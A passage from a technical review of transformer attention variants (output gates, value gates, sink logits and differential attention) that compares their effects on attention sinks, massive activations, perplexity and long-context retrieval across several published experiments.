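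Perplexity is the exponential of the error that training minimises, so its logarithm is fairer to compare. On that scale, the mixture-of-experts model improved by about 0.045 and the dense model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens by about 0.008. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from much of the same team, found a gain closer to the smaller figure, 0.007, in a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens. The headline drop in perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 is therefore probably near the top of the range of gains.

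Part of the benefit comes from more stable training. Gating removed most of the sudden spikes in training error, which allowed higher learning rates. In a 48-layer dense model trained on 1 trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity from 7.363 to 7.101 at the learning rate that worked best for the ungated model. At a rate about 50 percent higher, the ungated model's training collapsed, while the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.078.

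### Which property of the gate matters

Averaged over heads and layers, the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention in the ordinary mixture-of-experts model and 4.8 percent in the model with a gate per dimension. Qiu and colleagues then changed one feature of the gate at a time. The activation column below shows the largest hidden value in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | First-token attention | Largest activation | Perplexity |
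|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Per dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Per dimension, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before the weighted sum | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned constants, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Per dimension, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

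The first-token sink nearly disappears only if the gate has a separate value for each head, depends on the query token, and can come close to zero. This is expected if the sink exists to let individual heads output almost nothing. A gate shared by all heads can't silence one and leave another open. A gate on the values scales a token's value equally for every query token, and a constant gate is the same for every token. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can at most halve a head's output.

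Removing the sink and improving perplexity are partly separate effects of gating. The shared gate achieved about 85 percent of the full improvement in perplexity even though nearly a third of attention stayed on the first token. The gate with a floor of 0.5 achieved almost half of the improvement and left the sink practically intact.

The gate's position also mattered. Perplexity was 6.016 with a gate on the keys, 5.981 with one on the queries, and 6.017 with one after the final output matrix, all little better than with no gate.

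### Non-linearity or sparsity

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. The first is that the gate adds a non-linear step between the value matrix and the output matrix. Without it, only a weighted sum separates the two, so they amount to a single matrix, and the 128 dimensions between them limit what that matrix can express. The non-linear step makes the combination more expressive, which would explain why gates on the values and on the head's output help, while gates before or after the pair of matrices do little.

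Their second explanation is sparsity that depends on the query. The best gates have values mostly near zero, so they discard most of the head's output when that output is irrelevant to the current token.

The ablations show that the sparsity account fits the attention sinks well, but it fits the perplexity figures less well. Qiu and colleagues replaced the gate with normalisation of each head's output, which adds almost no parameters. This lowered perplexity to 5.847, achieving about two-thirds of the gate's improvement. But normalisation rescales every output to a standard length, which makes it harder for a head to stay silent. Much of the improvement therefore seems possible without heads staying silent.

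Some results don't fit the non-linearity explanation either. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the constant gate, which lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.917, probably helped by adding non-linearity. But multiplying each dimension by a constant is linear, and the output matrix could absorb the constants without changing what the model can compute. The gain must therefore come from a change in how training proceeds or from chance variation between runs. Qiu and colleagues also tried adding a linear function of the query token's vector to the head's output, with no activation function. This lowered perplexity to 5.882, well below the 5.953 of the model with the same number of extra parameters in query heads. Applying SiLU, a non-linear function, to the head's output lowered perplexity only to 5.975.

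*A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the non-linearity account by writing attention as a hierarchical mixture of experts, a weighted sum of simple functions arranged in levels. For ordinary attention, the number of noisy examples needed to recover the model's true parameters to within an error ε grows exponentially, on the order of exp(ε^(−1/τ)) for some positive constant τ. A suitable non-linear function on the values or on the head's output reduces this to the order of ε^(−4).

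The difference comes from a redundancy in the ordinary model. Doubling a value vector and halving the output weight that multiplies it leaves the result unchanged, so it is hard to determine the two separately from data. A function such as a sigmoid with a bias removes this redundancy. Non-linear steps on the queries or keys don't remove it, which is consistent with the poor results of gates in those positions.

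This has little bearing on how well a language model predicts. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that ordinary attention learns the correct *function* at nearly the best possible rate, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. Only the individual parameters are slow to recover, and a language model doesn't need to recover any particular set. Their "gate" is also a fixed function of the head's output or of the values, whereas the real gate is a multiplier computed from the query token. The SiLU test comes closest to their design and achieved about a fifth of the real gate's improvement, although they don't establish the faster rate for SiLU. Their simulations support the theory on data generated from the same kind of model, with inputs of two or three dimensions and starting parameters close to the true ones.

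### Long texts

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether models without sinks handle long texts better. They took the ordinary and gated dense models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained both further on sequences of 32k tokens. They then extended the context length to 128k without further training, using YaRN, which rescales how a model encodes token positions. They tested the models on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks.

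| Model | 4k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before YaRN | 88.89 | 79.50 | – | – |
| Gated, before YaRN | 90.56 | 79.77 | – | – |
| Ordinary, after YaRN | 82.90 | 37.94 | 37.51 | 31.65 |
| Gated, after YaRN | 88.13 | 72.88 | 66.60 | 58.82 |

After the extension, the gated model scored 58.82 at 128k and the ordinary model 31.65. The 32k results suggest that the gated model did better because it tolerates the change to its position encoding, rather than because gating helps it find things in long texts. The two models were almost equal at 32k before the extension, but afterwards the ordinary model's score at that length fell by 41.6 points and the gated model's by 6.9.

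Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model does worse because the rescaling disturbs the finely adjusted match between queries and the first token's key that its sinks depend on, but they offer no theory to support this. A short period of training after the extension might let an ordinary model readjust its sinks and narrow the gap. The near-tie at 32k also fits the arithmetic of Case A, since a gate doesn't change how a head divides its attention between relevant and irrelevant tokens.

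### The sink as an implicit gate

If ordinary heads use sinks to scale their own output, head outputs should be about the same size in models with and without a gate. In the gated mixture-of-experts model, the average absolute value in the heads' outputs was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which closely matched the model without a gate.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea more directly in their Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They varied the information available to the gate and measured the share of heads with a sink.

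| What determines the gate | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Current token vector, one gate per dimension | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Current token vector, one gate per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Current token vector, one gate for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Learned constants, one per dimension | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
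| Position in the text | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Identity of the token | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

They conclude that sinks are an implicit form of input-dependent gating, and that models stop forming them once an explicit gate does the same job. The last row adds to the ablations by Qiu and colleagues. A gate given only the current token's identity removes only about a third of the sinks. To replace nearly all of them, the gate needs the token's full vector, which includes context gathered by earlier layers. This suggests that the handicap described above, a gate that can't detect whether any key matches, is less common in practice than it might seem, because the query token's vector usually contains enough information to set the gate correctly. Perplexity barely changed, so the gate replaced the sinks in these models without much improving prediction.

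In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens but left the first 1,024 positions out of the training error, so that the model only had to predict tokens with a long context behind them. The share of heads with sinks dropped to 13.0 percent without a gate, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. They infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens, by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. The result is hard to reconcile with the over-mixing account of Barbero and colleagues, which predicts the strongest sinks in models that work with long contexts. The largest activation in this model rose tenfold, to 38,470, which is further evidence that massive activations and sinks can vary independently.

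### Outliers as a way to set the scale

The 2026 paper by Qiu and colleagues extends the idea of an implicit gate beyond attention. A sink's large logit scales down the weights of all other tokens, much as a massive activation scales down the other entries of its vector during normalisation. They call both effects outlier-driven rescaling. In their view, outliers contribute little content and mainly set the scale of everything else.

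Their most direct evidence comes from capping activations during training. Capping the residual stream of an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model at 100 made training collapse. With output gates, the model trained successfully even with a cap of 10, reaching a final error of 1.960, compared with 1.957 without a cap. The gates apparently removed most of the model's need for outlier activations.

This helps explain a puzzling result in the 2025 study. Qiu and colleagues had proposed that gating stabilises training because smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors. But when they limited the outputs of each block in an ordinary model to 300 or to 100, training at the high learning rate still failed. If the model depends on outliers for some function, limiting them removes that function, whereas a gate provides another way to perform it.

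The output gate is a substitute only within attention. In the 2-billion-parameter model it reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 2,800. The remaining outliers are what the 2026 paper calls residual sinks, a few dimensions that are large in nearly every token and not just in the first. Even Qwen3-Next, a released model with output gates, has one. Similarly, Kaul and colleagues found that off-by-one softmax reduced the outliers at the first token but not those elsewhere. Adding a second gate after each normalisation step reduced the largest activation further, to 430, and the training error from 1.957 to 1.951. In a model with about 24 billion parameters that already had output gates, the second gate raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8 at full precision and from 50.9 to 53.4 at 4 bits. The paper leaves open why training needs this rescaling.

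Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, study how the gate affects learning. In an ordinary model, nearly every later token attends to the first one, so their error signals add up in the first token's value vector. Earlier work had proposed that this buildup produces massive activations. An output gate shrinks each signal as it passes back through. Kim and colleagues confirmed this by recomputing the signals with and without the gate while holding the attention weights fixed. They also trained an ordinary model and a gated one, each with 410 million parameters. The signal at the first token was 25 times the average of the other tokens in the ordinary model and 5.7 times in the gated one, and the largest activation fell from 320 to 67. This could explain why a gate shared by all heads reduced massive activations by almost three-quarters in the 2025 ablations, even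 though much of the sink survived.

Kim and colleagues also claim that the gate weakens the sink's effect selectively instead of shrinking everything equally. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs vary together in a common pattern. In a 1-billion-parameter gated model, after all dimensions were put on the same scale, patterns closely aligned with the sink kept 74 percent of their strength after gating, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5 percent. Without that rescaling, the two groups kept almost the same small fraction, 4.7 and 4.4 percent. The selective effect also mostly disappeared when they replaced the separate gate values with their average. Since one gate per head removes sinks nearly as well as one per dimension, selective weakening is unlikely to be the main reason sinks disappear.

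## Gates on the values, and how much filtering adds to abstention

A single output gate per head scales everything the head has gathered by the same factor, so it can't change how much of the output comes from the relevant token. A value gate acts before the weighted sum. It multiplies each token's value vector by a number gⱼ between zero and one, which depends on the content of that vector:

y′ = a₁g₁v₁ + a₂g₂v₂ + … + aₙgₙvₙ

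There are two main ways to compute gⱼ. Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers*, proposed what Wang calls the projection gate. It passes a learned linear function of the value through a sigmoid. With the bias term b that Wang adds, the formula is

gⱼ = σ(w · vⱼ + b)

Wang's alternative, the norm gate, depends only on the length of the value vector, ‖vⱼ‖:

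gⱼ = σ(8(‖vⱼ‖/√d − τ))

Here d is the number of entries in the vector and τ is a threshold that each head learns. The norm gate greatly shrinks short value vectors and leaves long ones almost unchanged. The projection gate can suppress values that point in a particular direction, which the norm gate can't do.

Kim and colleagues point out that a value gate can't weaken a token for one query and not for another. An output gate can weaken a token for a single query, but only by weakening every other token for that query too.

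### A value gate as a reweighting and a scaling

Wang proves a short lemma that separates the two effects of a value gate. Let Z be the average gate value, weighted by attention:

Z = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ

With a sigmoid gate, Z is always above zero. Each term aⱼgⱼvⱼ can therefore be multiplied and divided by Z, which gives

y′ = Z × (ã₁v₁ + ã₂v₂ + … + ãₙvₙ), where ãⱼ = aⱼgⱼ / Z

The new weights ãⱼ are positive and add up to Z/Z = 1, which completes the proof. A value gate is therefore equivalent to taking an ordinary weighted average with different weights and then scaling the whole output.

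The new weights are the ones softmax would produce if log gⱼ were added to each token's logit. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) points out that changing the logits moves weight from the suppressed tokens to the others, while a value gate removes the suppressed contribution without redistributing its weight. The factor Z accounts for this loss.

In Case A (one relevant token at logit 5 and 1,000 irrelevant ones at 0), suppose the gate leaves the relevant value alone and multiplies the irrelevant values by 0.1. The relevant token keeps its weight of 0.129, while the irrelevant tokens' combined weight falls from 0.871 to 0.087. The total weight Z is then 0.216, and the relevant token's share of it rises from 13 percent to about 60 percent. In Case B (1,001 irrelevant tokens), gating every value to 0.1 cuts the total weight to 0.1, however long the text is, so a value gate can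 also provide some abstention.

These numbers apply when the 1,000 tokens are irrelevant to every query. If one of them is relevant to a later query and gets a logit of 5, the gate still multiplies its value by 0.1, so it contributes 0.013 instead of 0.129, and its share of the total is back to 13 percent. A value gate therefore works best on tokens that are rarely relevant to a head's queries.

A single multiplier per value also can't remove interference from a value that the head needs. If a value carries a useful fact along with traces of unrelated features, the gate shrinks both equally. It can still filter out tokens whose values are mostly interference.

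### Value-state gated attention

Bu and colleagues designed their gate to interrupt a feedback loop in training. If the heads that attend to a sink should be silent, training shrinks the sink's value, which lets the heads put still more weight on the sink without adding much to their output. With a gate, training can instead close the gate on the sink and leave the value at its normal length. A nearly shut gate also blocks the signal that would shrink the value.

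Kim and colleagues qualify this argument. Because the value determines its own gate, the error signal also reaches the value through the gate's formula. The signal along both paths vanishes as g approaches zero, but at intermediate g the second path can make the total signal stronger than it would be without a gate.

In tests on the 125-million-parameter OPT model, the gate lowered perplexity from 15.95 to 15.49, compared with 15.92 for a learnable sink. BERT's perplexity stayed at 4.52. The gate also made both models much easier to compress to 8-bit numbers. After compression, BERT's perplexity was 4.64 with the gate and 617 without it, and OPT's was 16.42 with the gate and 43.78 without it.

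It is unclear whether these results come from a value gate. The main text gives the formula above, but the appendix describes a gate that is computed from the value vectors at each position and multiplies the head's *output* there. This is an output gate, which can't filter individual tokens.

One of their experiments fits the appendix better. In a synthetic task, the model must copy the token before a trigger whenever the trigger appears, and attention doesn't help at any other position. The gated model learned this without a sink on the opening marker. But ordinary tokens can come before a trigger, so a value gate has to leave them open for every query, including those that don't need them. A head with such a gate would still need a sink to stay silent, for much the same reason as the softmax heads in Ran-Milo's proof.

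Sinks survived in two experiments in which the gate clearly acted on the values. In Wang's models with 124 million parameters, the first token received 6.0 percent of attention without a gate and 7.1 percent with a projection gate. The gated model closed its gate instead of shortening the first token's value. Qiu and colleagues' value-gated model also kept much of its sink.

### Measuring abstention and filtering separately

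A value gate gives a head some ability to abstain and some ability to filter, so comparing a gated model with an ordinary one can't show which ability helps. Wang therefore started with a sink logit, which provides only abstention, and measured how much a value gate added to it.

The study has eight variants: ordinary attention, off-by-one softmax, a sink logit, a sink token (a learned extra token at the start of every text), each of the two value gates, and the sink logit combined with each gate. Wang trained GPT-2-style models of roughly 10, 50, 124 and 350 million parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The training runs ranged from 0.2 to 5.8 billion tokens.

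Wang ran each variant with at least three random seeds. Runs with the same seed used the same text in the same order, so Wang could compare variants in pairs and remove much of the variation between runs. The table gives the average reduction in prediction error on held-out text, with its standard error. The last two rows compare the combined variants with the sink logit alone.

| Variant | 10M | 50M | 124M | 350M |
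|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one | 0.0160 ± 0.0027 | – | – | – |
| Sink token | 0.0025 ± 0.0041 | – | – | – |
| Sink logit | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 |
| Norm gate | 0.0037 ± 0.0026 | 0.0069 ± 0.0008 | 0.0059 ± 0.0012 | – |
| Projection gate | 0.0113 ± 0.0029 | 0.0094 ± 0.0011 | 0.0091 ± 0.0011 | – |
| Sink logit + norm gate | 0.0177 ± 0.0037 | 0.0106 ± 0.0015 | 0.0087 ± 0.0021 | 0.0187 ± 0.0060 |
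| Sink logit + projection gate | 0.0221 ± 0.0029 | 0.0133 ± 0.0018 | 0.0106 ± 0.0022 | 0.0193 ± 0.0057 |
| *Norm gate, added to sink logit* | −0.0008 ± 0.0013 | 0.0030 ± 0.0009 | 0.0036 ± 0.0006 | 0.0084 ± 0.0039 |
| *Projection gate, added to sink logit* | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

The sink logit with a projection gate had the lowest average error at every size, and it beat the sink logit alone for every seed. The two mechanisms therefore aren't interchangeable, but they do overlap, since at 124M their separate gains add up to 0.0143 and the combination gained only 0.0106. The sink token did poorly, probably because its value isn't fixed at zero, so any weight on it still adds something to the output.

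All of these gains are small. The ordinary models had errors of 4.21 at 10M and 3.03 at 350M, and no variant improved on its baseline by more than 0.7 percent. At 124M, Wang found no differences larger than the variation between random seeds on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, or on HellaSwag, which tests whether it can choose the most plausible ending to a description.

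Gains of this size may not carry over to larger models. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 20 changes to the transformer and used repeated baseline runs to measure noise. Only two passed a strict significance test at 1.2 billion parameters, and one of those failed to train stably at 3 billion. They also found that error on held-out text can be a poor guide to ability. Two changes to the attention output kept error within 2 to 3 percent of the baseline's but lowered scores on downstream tests by 6 to 16 points.

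### Whether filtering matters more in larger models

Wang's main finding is that filtering's share of the gain grows with scale. Wang calculates this share by dividing the gate's additional gain by the total gain of the combined variant. For the norm gate, the share is about zero at 10M, 28 percent at 50M, 41 percent at 124M and 45 percent at 350M. For the projection gate, it rises from 16 percent at 10M to 49 percent at 50M, then stays near half, at 51 percent at 124M and 46 percent at 350M.

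The 350M figure is an average of three very different results. Wang's losses for each seed give these gains for the projection gate:

| Seed (350M) | Gain from sink logit | Further gain from projection gate | Gate's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0013 | 0.0115 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.0271 | 0.0034 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0118 | 82% |
| Average | 0.0103 | 0.0089 | 46% |

Filtering did not contribute about half in any of the three runs. The gate improved on the sink logit each time, which is good evidence that it adds something, but three runs are too few to establish how much it contributes relative to abstention.

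The rise between the two smallest sizes is more convincing because the ranges across seeds don't overlap. The projection gate's share ranged from 10 to 27 percent at 10M parameters and from 40 to 58 percent at 50M. Parameter count may not be the only cause, because the 50M models also trained on almost five times as much text and on sequences of 1,024 tokens instead of 512.

The share also depends on the order in which the mechanisms are added. Wang starts with the sink logit, so any benefit that either mechanism could provide counts as abstention. Starting with the projection gate would credit the gate with 51 percent of the combined gain at 10M, 71 percent at 50M and 86 percent at 124M. These figures overestimate filtering, since a gate on its own also provides some abstention.

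The gain from abstention fell from 0.0185 at 10M to 0.0052 at 124M, which Wang attributes to the sinks that ordinary models form on their own. In ordinary models, the first token's share of attention rose from 6.0 percent at 124M to 11.1 percent at 350M, while the length of its value vector fell from 0.42 to 0.36 of the usual length. Larger models may get better at staying silent without help. They also use a sink logit more when they have one, with its share of attention rising from 12 percent at 10M to 54 percent at 350M. The spread at 350M is too wide to tell whether the gain from abstention kept falling.

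### How much of the gain is really filtering

The lemma splits a value gate's effect into new weights and a scaling by Z. Wang counts both as filtering because the contents of the values determine both. But Z shrinks the head's whole output, as abstention does, so some of the gain attributed to filtering could come from better control over how much each head outputs.

Wang tested the new weights on their own by adding log gⱼ to the logits, using the norm gate's formula without scaling by Z. The gain was −0.0017 at 10M, 0.0017 at 50M and −0.0001 at 124M. Training left the gates almost fully open, with average values of at least 0.987. This isn't surprising, since keys and values come from the same token vectors and a head can already learn to give certain kinds of token lower logits.

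Wang concludes that a value gate helps by removing values, which it can't do if the weights must still sum to one. But most of the benefit could also come from Z. A model that kept the ordinary weights and multiplied the output by Z would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

The gates do treat tokens differently. For each query, Wang calculated the attention-weighted standard deviation of the gate values across the tokens it attends to. A gate that scaled every token equally would score zero. The norm gate scored 0.054 at 10M, 0.170 at 50M and 0.177 at 124M, and the projection gate scored 0.092, 0.218 and 0.228. Both scores rose most between 10M and 50M, where filtering's share also rose.

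Most of this variation depends on the token being read rather than its context. At 124M, token identity accounted for 81 percent of the variance in the norm gate's values and 77 percent in the projection gate's. Both gates weaken newlines, punctuation, articles and conjunctions the most. The norm gate averaged between 0.36 and 0.43 for these tokens, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for words such as "not", "can" and "which".

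These averages are much closer together than the values of 1 and 0.1 used in the worked example. If the relevant token in Case A had a gate of 0.56 and the others had gates of 0.36, its share would rise only from 13 to 19 percent. Individual heads may separate tokens more sharply than the averages suggest.

### Adding interference on purpose

Wang also built a small task to test whether a value gate can remove interference in principle. A single head reads 64 items, each a feature from a large dictionary, and must detect which of 16 relevant features are present. The value space has 64 dimensions, and the dictionary holds up to eight times as many features. The keys carry no information about the items, so the attention weights can't favour the relevant ones.

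As the dictionary grew, the ordinary head's error rose quickly, and off-by-one softmax didn't help. The norm gate nearly matched a model in which Wang set every irrelevant value to zero by hand. This is probably because a linear value matrix can't cancel every irrelevant feature when features outnumber dimensions, but it can make most of them short enough for a threshold to remove. When the keys did contain information about the items' contents, the gate had no advantage, because the attention weights could already distinguish the relevant items.

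To test for filtering in the trained language models, Wang corrupted their value vectors before any gate acted, without retraining the models. In each head, Wang took the shortest quarter of the value vectors and added to each a vector pointing in the direction of a real value from the same head, nearly always from a different text. The dose was the length of the added vector, expressed as a multiple of the head's median value length.

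The table shows how much each dose raised prediction error, and how much attention the targeted values and the sink logit received before the corruption.

| Variant | Dose 0.2 | Dose 0.4 | Dose 0.8 | Dose 1.6 | Attention on targeted values | Attention on sink logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **124M** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 0.110 | 2.63 | 4.95 | 36% | – |
| Sink logit | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 3.16 | 20% | 31% |
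| Norm gate | 0.004 | 0.042 | 4.40 | 6.82 | 44% | – |
| Projection gate | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.26 | 1.89 | 22% | – |
| Sink logit + norm gate | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.51 | 5.54 | 30% | 19% |
| Sink logit + projection gate | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 1.77 | 19% | 20% |
| **350M** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 0.019 | 0.119 | 0.86 | 5.92 | 46% | – |
| Sink logit | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.10 | 5.05 | 13% | 53% |
| Sink logit + norm gate | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.65 | 6.48 | 27% | 35% |
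| Sink logit + projection gate | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 17% | 23% |

The sink logit can't remove corruption from a value, so it must protect the model by reducing attention to that value. At 124M, it cut attention on the targeted values from 36 to 20 percent, and at a dose of 0.4 it reduced the damage by about four-fifths. The norm gate provides the clearest evidence of filtering. With this gate, attention on the targeted values was 44 percent, higher than in the ordinary model, but the damage was less than half as large at the two lower doses, so the gate must have removed much of the interference. The projection gate seems to protect the model in both ways.

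The norm gate fails at a dose of 0.8, where the damage is 4.40 compared with 2.63 in the ordinary model. An addition that long can lift a short value above the gate's threshold, so the gate lets the corrupted value through. The projection gate holds up better, but it is vulnerable to additions along the direction it has learned to measure. In a test that corrupted half of the values at 124M, a dose of 0.4 along that direction raised the error by 0.562, compared with 0.052 along a random direction.

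When interference is small, filtering adds little to the sink logit's benefit. In the 124M model at a dose of 0.4, the damage was 0.021 with the sink logit alone and 0.020 with either gate added. The projection gate made a large difference only at the highest dose, where it reduced the damage from 3.16 to 1.77 in the 124M model and from 5.05 to 1.10 in the 350M model.

The choice of targets also puts the ordinary model at a disadvantage. Its sinks work because their value vectors are short, so many of them are probably among the corrupted values. Corrupting a sink's value makes a nearly silent head output interference, whereas a sink logit has no value vector to corrupt. Some of the ordinary model's damage therefore comes from losing its way to abstain, and the comparison can't separate this from the lack of a filter. Wang also ran the test on only one seed per variant.

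### Value gates in a larger model

Wang's comparisons stop at 350 million parameters and use a single corpus. The best evidence at a larger scale comes from Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models. One value gate per head added only 0.2 million parameters and lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.808, nearly as low as the 5.792 from one output gate per head. They computed the value gate from the token's residual-stream vector instead of from its value. They also didn't combine it with a sink logit, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from filtering.

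## Differential attention: subtracting a second attention map

Sink logits and output gates don't remove attention noise, and value gates remove only part of it. Differential attention targets this noise directly. Each head computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts one from the other, which cancels the weight common to both. Ye, Dong and colleagues compare this to noise-cancelling headphones in *Differential Transformer* (2024). Four of them published a second version in January 2026 that changes what a head can do.

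### How the first version works

A differential head computes two queries for the current token and two keys for every visible token, but only one value vector per token. The first query and the first keys give one set of softmax weights, aⱼ. The second query and the second keys give another, a′ⱼ. The head then computes

y = (a₁ − λa′₁)v₁ + (a₂ − λa′₂)v₂ + … + (aₙ − λa′ₙ)vₙ

Each set of weights adds up to one, so the net weights add up to 1 − λ.

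The multiplier λ is a learned number that all the heads in a layer share, and it stays the same for every token and every text. To make it learn at a similar pace to the rest of the model, Ye and colleagues build it from four learned vectors:

λ = exp(p₁ · r₁) − exp(p₂ · r₂) + λ₀

The constant λ₀ sets the starting value. In layer l it equals 0.8 − 0.6 exp(−0.3(l − 1)), which gives 0.2 in the first layer, 0.36 in the second and almost 0.8 in deep layers.

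The head then normalises y to a standard length and multiplies it by the constant 1 − λ₀. Early in training, the two sets of weights are similar, so the subtraction leaves an output only about 1 − λ₀ times as long as usual. Normalisation restores the length but would also enlarge the error signals by a factor of about 1/(1 − λ₀). Multiplying by 1 − λ₀ cancels this enlargement, so differential models can use the same training settings as ordinary ones.

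Computing two sets of scores per head would double the number of operations needed for scoring, so Ye and colleagues halve the number of heads and double the length of each value vector. Their model with 3 billion parameters has 12 heads per layer, while the ordinary version has 24, and the two use about the same number of parameters and operations.

### What the subtraction does to the weights

In Case A (one relevant token at logit 5 and 1,000 irrelevant ones at 0), suppose the second set of weights is uniform, so every token gets 1/1,001. With λ at 0.8, the head subtracts about 0.0008 from each token's weight. The relevant token's weight barely changes, falling from 0.129 to 0.128. Each irrelevant token's weight was only 0.00087, so the subtraction removes most of it, and their combined weight falls from 0.871 to 0.072. The relevant token's share of the net weight rises from 13 to 64 percent.

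The result depends heavily on λ. The table also covers Case B, in which all 1,001 tokens are irrelevant, and gives the weights before any normalisation.

| λ | Case A: relevant token | Case A: irrelevant tokens | Case A: relevant token's share | Case B: total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.129 | 0.871 | 13% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.129 | 0.371 | 26% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.072 | 64% | 0.2 |
| 0.87 | 0.128 | 0.002 | 99% | 0.13 |
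| 0.95 | 0.128 | −0.078 | – | 0.05 |

The noise cancels almost perfectly when λ equals the irrelevant tokens' weight in the first set, 0.871 here. A larger λ makes these tokens' net weights negative, so the head subtracts their values from its output.

No single λ suits every text. With 10,000 irrelevant tokens, a λ of 0.8 raises the relevant token's share only from 1.5 to 7 percent. With 100, the same λ subtracts too much and leaves the irrelevant tokens with a combined weight of −0.39. If the relevant token gets almost no weight in the second set, subtraction divides that token's share by 1 − λ, a fivefold increase when λ is 0.8. The head can adapt by changing the second set of weights. For example, it could place part of that weight on an attention sink with a tiny value vector, which would subtract less from the other tokens.

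Subtraction also lets a head focus without extreme logits. In Case A, the relevant token needs a logit of 9.1 to reach a 90 percent share under ordinary softmax, but only 5.4 with a uniform second set and a λ of 0.8.

In Case B the two sets of weights are identical, so a λ of 0.8 cuts the total weight to 0.2. But the first version then normalises the output, so the head writes a vector of about the same length for every query token, whether or not any of the tokens it attends to are relevant. Even an ordinary sink can't silence the head, because if 99 percent of the weight sits on a token with a value of zero, normalisation magnifies the contribution of the other 1 percent. The head can stay silent only if its output points in a direction that the output matrix maps to almost nothing. The first version therefore reduces attention noise without giving heads a direct way to stay silent. It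 also doesn't filter the contents of the value vectors, since each net weight multiplies a whole vector.

### How much it improves prediction

Ye and colleagues report that a differential transformer can match an ordinary one with about 65 percent of the parameters or training tokens. To compare parameters, they trained both kinds of model at five sizes, from 830 million to 13.1 billion, and fitted curves to the results. On these curves, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matches an ordinary one with 11 billion. To compare training tokens, they tracked a 3-billion-parameter model of each kind up to 360 billion tokens. The differential model needed 160 billion tokens to match the ordinary model at 251 billion.

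The token comparison is the better evidence because its 3-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 100 tokens per parameter. In the size comparison, every model was trained on only about 10 billion tokens, which is less than one per parameter for the largest.

Both percentages also make a small difference look large. At 1.4 billion parameters, the prediction error was 3.062 with differential attention and 3.087 without. Error falls slowly as models grow, so a gap of 0.025 corresponds to many extra parameters. The gap is still larger than any gain in Wang's experiments with sink logits and value gates, and it lies within the range of about 0.007 to 0.045 that Qiu and colleagues found for output gates.

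Differential attention also runs more slowly. With 3 billion parameters and sequences of 4,096 tokens, training speed fell from 7,491 to 6,718 tokens per second, even with custom code for the attention step. If the model needs 36 percent fewer tokens, training would still take about 29 percent less time.

The longest run, on 1 trillion tokens, had no matching ordinary model. The differential model averaged 60.6 percent on seven standard tests, compared with 57.5 for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 and 56.8 for StableLM-base-alpha-3B-v2, two open models that other groups trained on as many tokens. StableLM-3B-4E1T is a closer comparison, because Ye and colleagues followed its training recipe and data choices. After 1 trillion tokens, it matched the differential model on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but scored lower on ARC-Easy (school science), with 66.6 against 72.9, and on WinoGrande (resolving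 pronouns), with 63.2 against 67.1.

The lead was smaller when Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 350 billion tokens with the same settings. The differential model averaged 56.2 percent and the ordinary one 55.4 percent. When the prompt included five worked examples, the averages were 58.0 and 56.4 percent.

### Finding facts among distractors

The gains are much larger on tasks that resemble Case A. In one test, Ye and colleagues hid short sentences in a long text, each assigning a "magic number" to a city, and asked for the numbers of one or two cities. The other hidden sentences were distractors. In texts of 4,096 tokens, both models were perfect when only one sentence was hidden. When six were hidden and the question asked about two cities, the differential model's accuracy was 0.85 and the ordinary model's was 0.55.

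They then trained both models on another 1.5 billion tokens to handle texts of up to 64k tokens, and tested them by hiding eight sentences in a text and asking for one of them. At 64k tokens, average accuracy was 0.86 for the differential model and 0.52 for the ordinary one. The gap was largest when the answer was a quarter of the way into the text, where the differential model scored 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.12.

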